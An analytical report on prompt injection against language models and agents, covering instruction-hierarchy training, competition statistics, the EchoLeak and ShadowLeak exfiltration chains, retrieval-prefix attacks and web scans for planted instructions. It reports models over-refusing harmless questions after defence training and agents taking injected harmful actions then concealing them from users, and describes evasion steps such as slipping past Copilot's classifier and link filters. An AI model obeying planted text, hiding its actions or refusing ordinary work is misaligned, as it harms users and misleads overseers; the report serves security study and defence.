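A user's messages have the same authority throughout the conversation. The user may choose the language or topic within the operator's limits but may not cancel those limits, and the model can learn this from examples. The authority of an instruction in a document is harder to determine because it depends on what the user asked for.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence that handling conflicts between the system prompt and the user is a separate skill from handling conflicts that come from a tool's output. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), it tested 37 model variants on 2,336 scenarios and found that good performance on the first kind of conflict did not predict good performance on the second.

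The advantage holds only if the labels are correct. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so software that puts a user's words under a system label gives those words the operator's authority. Even correct labels are not always enough. *Position, Role or Label?* cites an experiment in which models classified text by the role it sounded like. Attacks that placed forged reasoning in user messages and tool outputs succeeded against leading models 60% of the time.

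### Where the ranking fails

Some legitimate requests look just like overrides. A user who writes that the returns policy changed this morning may be passing on real news or inventing an exception, and the model can't tell which from the ranking. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on harmless messages written to resemble jailbreaks and on innocent questions about the system prompt.

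In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two related defences that train a model on examples of attacks. They gave the defended models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 6% of general-knowledge questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The undefended model refused 4% of those placed second. The defended model probably learned to reject late text instead of hostile text, because attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt. Hierarchy training with tasks that penalise refusal should reduce this problem but might not eliminate it.

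Training data can also omit whole kinds of conflict. A task has a goal, such as summarising a text, and constraints, such as a word limit. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that existing hierarchy training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, even though goal hijacking often means replacing one goal with another. Adding examples of these conflicts improved how well two open models followed the hierarchy on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

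The ranking may also have too few levels to distinguish the people involved. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a group chat with administrators, moderators and ordinary members. They all share the role of "user", so the ranking offers no basis for preferring an administrator's instruction to a member's.

Earlier models also struggled with long system prompts. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with one to 20 rules at once, and their pass rates quickly approached zero as the number of rules increased. Operators who add a rule after every incident could therefore make models less likely to follow the old ones.

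### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study by the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, provides the best side-by-side comparison between classes of prompt injection. For four weeks in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a behaviour that participants had to elicit from the agent, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times (about 3.4%).

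The study breaks down success by user session instead of by attempt, which gives higher figures because a session can contain several attempts.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of a harmful or unauthorised objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

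Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action, even though a direct attacker can hold a conversation with the agent and adjust to its replies. Models may have learned to resist users' overrides better than instructions in outside content, but other differences could also explain the gap. The two kinds of attack did not cover the same mix of scenarios, and entrants could choose where to spend their effort. A direct attacker also often has to ask openly for something forbidden, which ordinary safety training may catch.

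The low success rate of direct attacks did not guarantee that any particular operator was safe. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour once direct and indirect attacks were combined. Some attacks also took little skill to reuse. One template with a blank for the harmful request worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### Figures for 2026

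OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in an automated test. It failed to resist about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 480 indirect ones. Indirect injection again appears to be the harder problem, though both failure rates are far below those of 2025.

These numbers can't be combined with the competition's to show a trend. OpenAI tested its own model with an automated attacker, and Astra's training used the same approach. The test therefore shows that Astra has learned to resist that style of attack, but a patient person with an original idea might do better than the automated attacker.

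Guo and colleagues tested this kind of persistence in a study published in March 2026. They paid 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after hierarchy training, and let them refine each attack after seeing the result. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually of $510. The last column shows the number of attempts divided by the number of tasks the workers broke, a rough estimate of effort.

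| Model | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | About 90 |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 52 | About 450 |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 43 | About 610 |

Training the model raised the number of attempts needed per success roughly fivefold, but the workers still broke about one task in nine. The tasks were simple rules of the same types as those in the training data, such as keeping a PIN secret, which probably favoured the trained model. The workers also came from many occupations, and security specialists might have needed fewer attempts.

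The team also trained an attacking model against the hardened version of GPT-5-Mini, which was kept fixed. The attacker seldom succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout training. A deployed model is in a similar position because it stays the same between updates while attackers keep learning.

Jailbreak results add some indirect evidence about resistance to direct injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors, including in a test where automated attackers adapt over several turns and one unsafe reply counts as a failure. But a direct injection may only ask for a forbidden discount, which would not test the model's safety training.

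### Is direct injection mostly solved?

The claim is nearly true for crude overrides against the newest models. A well-known command to ignore previous instructions now rarely works on a model like Astra. But many applications probably still run on smaller or older models to save money, and people who kept trying succeeded against the untrained GPT-5-Mini on more than a third of its tasks.

It is not true of persistent attackers who adapt. In July 2024, soon after OpenAI had introduced the hierarchy in its models, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary". Willison relayed the finding in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Models have improved greatly since then, but system instructions still should not be treated as a security boundary wherever one successful attack would do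 serious harm. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that training makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they will fail.

Direct injection has also become a smaller share of what security researchers worry about, as Zhang and colleagues and others turn to agents that read outside content and take actions. The number of attempts could well be rising even so, because typing an override takes almost no effort and every new public chatbot is another place to try one. None of the tests above measured how often ordinary users try.

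The number of successful injections may still have fallen, because attempts would have to grow a hundredfold to offset a drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.01%. That much growth seems unlikely for an established application, though it is possible for a whole industry over several years.

Prompt leaking is an exception, because the risk adds up across users. A dealer can cancel one fraudulent car sale and correct the bot, but once one user extracts and publishes a system prompt, every other attacker can read it. If a million users each tried once and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, there would be about 100 leaks. Operators should therefore assume that their system prompt will become public, and keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

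## Indirect injection: instructions in content the agent reads

In an indirect injection, the attacker usually can't talk to the agent and has to wait for someone else's request to bring the planted text into its context. The attacker therefore has less control and gets less feedback than someone typing into a chatbot. The potential damage is greater, though, because the agent has the victim's access to email, files and code.

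### The stages of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants an accounts clerk's email assistant to send out a supplier contract without anyone noticing. The attacker first has to place instructions where the assistant can read them. Emailing them requires only the clerk's address, but a spam filter may block the message. If the attacker posts them in a website comment instead, a moderator may delete the comment.

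The assistant then has to retrieve the text. This is easy for the attacker if the clerk asks for a summary of today's mail. If the assistant instead searches the inbox by topic, the attacker has to guess what the clerk will ask about and how the search works. A fake invoice for printer toner probably won't come up when the clerk asks about travel expenses.

Next, the model has to interpret the text as an instruction to follow. The attacker needs wording that works on the victim's model, often without knowing which model that is. A well-trained model may ignore the instruction or warn the user about it.

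The agent also has to be able to carry out the action. The attacker must know or guess which tools the agent has and what they can access. The attempt fails if the assistant can't send mail to strangers, or if the software asks the clerk to approve each message and the clerk refuses.

The last stage is concealment. The attacker needs to know what the user will see and keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack. If the assistant reports that it forwarded a contract, the clerk can warn the supplier. Concealment gives the attacker time to use what they stole and to repeat the attack, though it matters less when the damage is immediate.

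The chance that a single attempt gets through every stage is a product:

P(success) = P(placed) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(completed) × P(concealed),

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. With invented values of 90%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 50%, about one email in 900 succeeds. If the attacker finds a way to raise retrieval from 5% to 100%, success becomes 20 times as likely, and the model would have to follow injected text 20 times less often to make up for it. Benchmarks that put the payload straight into the context measure only the last three factors.

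### How the channels compare

How hard each stage is depends on where the attacker puts the text. The channels below come from Li and colleagues' list and from the places where Dziemian and colleagues put payloads in their competition.

| Channel | Who can write there | What brings the text into the context | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone with a website or a place to comment | A search, or a link that the agent follows | The agent has to visit that page |
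| Email and documents | Anyone who can email the victim or share a file | A search of the mailbox, or a request to read recent mail | Spam filters and competition from genuine mail |
| Code repositories | Anyone who can propose a change to the code | The agent reviews the change or opens the file | Developers may read the same text |
| Tool outputs | Anyone who can fill in a field, such as a product review | The agent looks up that record | The attacker has to guess which records matter |
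| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | The software loads them before the task starts | Someone has to install the tool |
| Screenshots | The owner of a page, or an advertiser on it | The agent looks at the screen | The text has to be legible in the image |

Web pages and emails also reach the agent through tools, so "tool outputs" here means structured records such as orders, reviews and calendar entries.

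Tool descriptions are unusual because the attacker can skip the retrieval stage. Once a user installs a malicious tool, its description enters the context whether or not the agent calls the tool. Li and colleagues include such descriptions in what they call protocol-level injection, which exploits standards for connecting agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). But placement is harder than with email, because the attacker has to either persuade someone to install the tool or take over one that people already use.

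Channels also differ in how easily an attacker can hide text from people. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) put white text on the white background of a blog post. A visitor would see an ordinary article about artificial intelligence, but an agent that extracts the page's text would also get the hidden instructions. These were to look up a secret project code in the company's knowledge base, add it to a web address and open that address, which delivered the code to the attacker's server. White text on a white background would not work against an agent that sees only a screenshot.

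The team tested 1,068 versions of the payload once on each of 28 models. The success rate was 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4, 28.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and zero for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Plain wording worked best. Encoding the instructions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, had once been an effective disguise but seldom worked in these tests.

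These rates cover only what happens after an agent reaches the malicious page, because the researchers sent each agent there directly. The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Grok 4 was one of the more resistant models.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats, then adding the results to the model's context, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can use Copilot, but the mailboxes it searches can receive email from anyone. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, used a single email to extract internal data.

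**Getting past the input filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected prompts in incoming content. The team worded the email as instructions for the employee who received it, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

The team didn't know exactly how Copilot searched the mailbox, but they assumed it split long messages into chunks and compared each chunk with the employee's question. So they wrote a long email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the malicious instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

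The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. The context could include earlier messages in the chat and any internal documents that Copilot had retrieved. Copilot couldn't send email itself, so the team needed another way to get the data out.

The team first had Copilot include the address in its answer as a link. Copilot removed ordinary external links but missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the team switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically by sending a request to the image's address.

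The browser blocked this request because Microsoft allowed Copilot's page to load images only from an approved list of sites. The team searched the list for a site that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker. A Microsoft Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

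**Hiding the source.** Copilot normally names the documents behind its answers. The attacker's email, worded as if for a human reader, said never to mention the email for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than an apparently broken link or image.

The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context. Ravia does not give a success rate, so EchoLeak shows that the whole chain could work, but not how often it would have worked.

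Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, as listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

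Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link. EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to click on anything or direct the assistant to the malicious content. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system".

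Closing the Teams route alone would have stopped the zero-click version, but an attacker could still have used the link and hoped the user clicked it. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's context, which would address an earlier stage of the attack. This separation would make the assistant less useful, since an employee may well want an answer that draws on both.

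A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that this request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This, too, was a demonstration, not a known criminal campaign.

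### Will the agent ever read the planted text?

One objection to research on indirect injection is that testers often skip the hardest step, which is getting the agent to read the payload. They put the payload in the latest email and have the user ask for the latest email, or they build a collection in which the malicious document is the obvious search result. In a real inbox with thousands of messages, the agent might never read the malicious one.

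Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, tested this. They studied systems that search by meaning. In these systems, an embedding model, E, converts each text into a list of numbers. The software compares the user's question q with each document D using cosine similarity,

sim(E(q), E(D)) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software then retrieves the documents with the highest scores, in this case the top five.

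The objection was correct for ordinary payloads. The researchers added one malicious text to each of 11 standard document collections, some with millions of documents, and the search never returned it. A text that tells a model to ignore its other information has little in common with a question about tax or medicine, so genuine documents score higher.

An attacker can fix this by adding a short prefix to the payload. The researchers' program generates random prefixes, measures how similar each resulting text is to the expected question, and uses fragments from the best prefixes more often in the next round. It needs to query the embedding model but doesn't need to see the other documents. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost about $0.21 per target question.

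Prefixes of five to ten tokens achieved almost perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. Collections with many documents close to the question were harder, regardless of size. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically achieved retrieval rates above 80%.

The attacker still has to predict what the user will ask, though not word for word. Rephrasing the question reduced retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and optimising the prefix for several phrasings restored it. Knowing which embedding model the system uses also helps, because prefixes built for one model often worked less well on another. The researchers suspect that a real attack would need at least a good guess at the model.

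The study did not cover systems that combine keyword search with search by meaning (hybrid search), or that use another model to reorder the results. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on such searches. Its test pages reached the top ten results about 94% of the time under keyword search and 92% under hybrid search. A filter for signs of search manipulation and embedded instructions, set to withhold no more than 0.5% of clean results on a calibration sample, reduced these figures to 16% and 15%. These reductions apply only to the kinds of page the researchers built, and an attacker who knew about the filter could try others.

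*SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that each additional search gives an agent another chance to encounter text planted by an attacker. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes bait documents that give the agent an exact phrase to search for next. If the phrase is unusual enough, the attacker's other documents are likely to be the best match.

Some attacks hardly depend on search. An agent asked to review a proposed code change will read that change, and one asked to summarise today's mail will read today's mail. The objection is therefore strongest for crude payloads in large collections and weakest when the user's task already directs the agent to the attacker's text.

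### From a poisoned email to stolen keys

Chang, Bao and colleagues also tested whether a retrieved payload would lead to harm. They used a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the energy company's email, and had a language model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask. For each question they added one malicious email meant to make the agent run a program that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

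When a single agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the whole task, it ran the program in 2–4% of trials. The researchers also split the task among three agents, one to search the email, one to run code and one to coordinate the other two. With the most effective prefix, which also included the user's question, the GPT-4o team ran the program in 80% of trials.

The researchers suggest that dividing the work removed useful context. The agent that ran the code never saw the suspicious email or the user's question. It received a program from a teammate and had little reason to doubt it. The missing context affects the action stage, so a model's resistance when working alone may be a poor predictor of its resistance in a team.

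The optimised prefix mattered less for retrieval here than in the larger collections. Repeating the user's question at the start of the email also got it retrieved every time, and the program ran in 56% of trials. The researchers think closer similarity to the question also makes the agent more likely to follow the payload. The evidence for this is thin, since the test used ten questions with five repeats of each.

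GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models. A rate measured in one setup also may not carry over to another. In the same paper, GPT-4o mini was less vulnerable than GPT-4o in the team but more vulnerable alone. Newer studies cover the stages separately. Zhou and colleagues tested retrieval, and Dziemian and colleagues tested what more recent models do once the text is in the context. Neither study repeats the full attack, from a poisoned mailbox to stolen keys, on a 2026 model.

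### The competition published in March 2026

Dziemian and colleagues describe the broadest test of those later stages, a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers, led by Gray Swan, built 41 scenarios and left the first four out of the final results.

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Where the payload was | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
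| Tool use | 18 | Fields in a tool's output, such as a message or review | 4.8% |
| Computer use | 8 | Sidebars, advertisements and similar parts of the screen | 3.1% |
| Coding | 15 | Comments, configuration files and descriptions of code changes | 2.5% |

Each harmful action was related to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contained instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To win, the entrant had to make the agent do this and reply to the user without revealing it.

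The lower rate for coding may not mean that coding agents are safer. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real sessions, which may look more like the material developers use in safety training. Entrants also chose where to spend their effort, which may have affected the rate.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 counted scenarios and Opus in 13. The type of agent made a large difference for some models. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. For Opus, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%.

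Requiring concealment lowered these figures considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of tries and hid it in about 53% of those. Opus hid the action only about 24% of the time it took it, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of tries, four times its headline rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for actions that can't be undone, such as sending out a password.

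### Attacks that work on several models

The organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones. The 44 attacks collected from Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus.

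An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. A payload that works on one of the most resistant models has a good chance of working on others. The exact percentages are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample and entrants may have adapted ideas that had already worked on other models.

Some payloads also worked across tasks with only minor changes. The most widely successful family told the model it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's text as the control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper takes this as a sign of a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, since a flaw in one company's model would not explain it.

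### Are more capable models harder to attack?

In the competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Across the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. With so few models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Even if it is real, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

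Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did better, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Rall and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance. The most likely explanation is that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

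### What real attackers would not know

Dziemian and colleagues caution that their entrants knew things a real attacker would have to find out or guess, such as which tools the agent had used and the ID of the email to mark as read. The organisers also guaranteed that the agent would read the payload and asked developers to switch off any extra filters.

The paper's rates are only a rough upper bound. The average includes many failed attempts by less skilled entrants, so a capable attacker with the same information could exceed it. An attacker with less information might do much worse, unless the payload required no inside knowledge. The EchoLeak email, for example, did not name a document to steal but left the model to select the most sensitive information.

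## Indirect injections found on the public web

Competitions and laboratory tests measure what happens once an agent reads a payload, but not how many payloads it might encounter. The public web is the easiest place to look for them because anyone can download large parts of it. Researchers have searched billions of pages for text addressed to AI models and found thousands of examples. Most were jokes, protests or bot traps written by site owners, and a much smaller number were attempts to steal or destroy something.

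### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first searched for phrases common in known attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were false alarms, typically research papers and security articles that quoted an attack to explain it. The researchers therefore used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether it seemed out of place on the page. People then reviewed the results.

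Some of the injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change an assistant's tone. Others asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors, in one case with elaborate text apparently generated by a marketing tool. Other site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed the rest as malicious. A few of these tried to steal data, and others contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine.

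The malicious examples were crude. Most seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and Google saw little use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no base count. A rise from 25 to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily happen by chance. If detections were independent, the first count would have to be about 90 before a 32% rise was clearly more than chance. The real threshold is higher because one site owner can paste the same text onto hundreds of pages, so detections are not independent. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the snapshots.

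Three months is also too short to establish a lasting trend. The scan leaves out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, but the 32% figure alone is weak support for that forecast.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They built this list from typical phrases in research and news reports, then added alternative wordings. The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked these, judging similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 as injections, so more than half of the matches were false alarms.

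The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A site owner can put an injection on every page by changing one server setting, so counting hosts gives a better idea of how many people chose to do this. But on a job board, each page may have a different author, so counting pages is more informative.

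The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links. This added 3,312 injections on 1,757 hosts, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. These additions don't change the estimate of eight pages per million, because the team retrieved only matching pages from the two services and so has no total to divide by. But 86% of the hosts in the combined collection came from these services, which shows how much a crawl can miss.

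Much of the text was recycled. After replacing details such as numbers with placeholders, Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of them covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another, a request for a story about a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages of only two hosts.

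In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, unlike the usual picture of indirect injection, in which an attacker sneaks text onto someone else's page. Another 17.6% were in material that others publish on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with each page. Browsers don't display headers, and an agent's model receives them only if the agent's software passes them on.

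To find out how old the injections were, the team looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Share of archived pages that already had an injection |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 66% |

Most of these pages were therefore not part of a recent surge. The figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, though, because the team started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, which leaves out pages that had one in 2024 and later removed it. In January 2026, the team reloaded pages with injections in their HTML, the code that defines a page's content and layout, and found that about 34% of those injections were gone. Some had been in job advertisements or other listings that had expired.

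Agents that mostly visit well-known sites may encounter fewer than eight injected pages per million. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. But job boards and shops had elevated rates, even on some popular sites, and people might well send agents there.

### Pranks, protests and theft

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the 15,387 injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows overlap.

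| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the model's output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a command, such as one that deletes data | 157 | 24 |
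| Steal secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Commands and theft account for at most 170 injections, or about 1% of the total, on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in eight million.

Any trend therefore depends on which injections are counted. If theft and destructive commands doubled while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by about 1%. If everyone who used the random-number template removed it, the total would fall by 23%. The total could fall while theft increased rapidly, or rise only because more site owners had become annoyed with AI companies.

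If Google's malicious category was similarly small and concentrated on a few dozen sites, a handful of site owners could have produced the whole 32% rise.

Researchers also draw the line between a prank and an attack in different places. Khodayari and colleagues treat a request to print "cabbage" five million times as an offensive attempt at disruption, but Google might have called it a harmless prank. If every attempt at disruption counts as an attack, at least 58% of the injections are attacks. Some protests also use threatening language without seriously attempting sabotage. For example, one notice forbidding AI companies to train on a page ended by telling the model to delete itself.

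*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a more recent search, which found an even wider gap between the number of sites with text meant for AI systems and the number attempting injection. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million page responses from the September 2026 crawl and found 7,959 sites with headers meant for AI systems. Almost all of these headers pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were playing pranks. A follow-up search of llms.txt files, which sites provide for AI models to read, found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

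A header that looks like an attack may have an innocent explanation. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* discusses a site called AgentPwn, whose header urged agents to run a command as part of a supposed security check. The command started a legitimate security tool, and the site was a research project's honeypot, a decoy for studying how agents behave.

Hidden injections seem far more common where writers expect an AI to judge them. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, from Search Engine Journal, cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, roughly 1% of which contained hidden injections, more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut scattered tiny white text through a court filing, telling any AI that processed the document to agree with it, and the court later sanctioned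 him.

Some academic papers have also contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Some authors claimed they were trying to catch reviewers who used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who identified 18 such manuscripts, rejected this explanation because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A real trap could have told the AI not to review the paper. An agent that screens applicants or reviews documents may therefore encounter injections much more often than one that browses ordinary websites.

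### Do models obey the injections already online?

Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 distinct injections from their collection. They asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each injection and gave them the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. People checked every response. The rates below are averages over all 13 models.

| Format | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
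|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML code stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the easiest to mislead and followed 8% of the plain-text injections. The other model groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The structure of a page probably helps because most site owners hide these injections from human visitors. The HTML shows a model when a sentence is in a comment or has the same colour as the background. Ordinary article text rarely has such features, so they suggest the sentence is not part of what the user wanted summarised. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues and puts the instruction next to genuine sentences.

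Technical failures explain some of the apparent resistance but little of the difference. Full HTML pages can be too long for a model to process at once, and a model that fails to produce a summary can't follow an injection either. Without the trials that had errors, the rates are still only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

Another complication is that only the raw response included headers. If some of the 100 injections were in headers, the model couldn't have seen them in the first three formats. Those trials would count as failures, making the rates for these formats too low.

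Many models detected that something was wrong. The two closed-source models, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed 0.6% of the injections across all formats and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of trials. But in six trials across the whole experiment, a model identified the injection and still followed it, so a warning in the reply does not guarantee that the attack failed.

Combining the two studies' main figures gives a rough idea of the scale. If 8 pages in a million carry an injection and models follow 3.9% of them, an agent reading plain text would follow about one injection for every three million pages. The result would usually be a spoiled summary. This is only an illustration, because the test weighted every distinct injection equally, while a few common ones dominate the web.

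The test also covered only summaries and gave the models no tools, so it can't show whether an agent that followed an injection in its summary would also delete a file or send money.

The user's own instructions can greatly affect whether a model follows outside text. In October 2026, Signals Corps gave test headers to three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Andrews, the models ignored the headers by default. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier point that the authority of outside text depends on what the user asked for.

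### Payloads that ask for money

Most reports about theft and destruction come from companies that sell protection against them. Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Signals Corps have a commercial reason to draw attention to the threat. Their examples may still be real, and Signals Corps reported that most of its finds were pranks. But a collection of alarming payloads doesn't show how common such payloads are, especially when the company searched for them and gives no total.

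Forcepoint published ten payloads in the same week as Google's post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that contained a PayPal link and full instructions for paying a fixed $5,000. Another was designed to make coding assistants delete files. A third contained a request for a secret API key, which gives access to an online service, and an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest. That payload may therefore have been part of an exercise.

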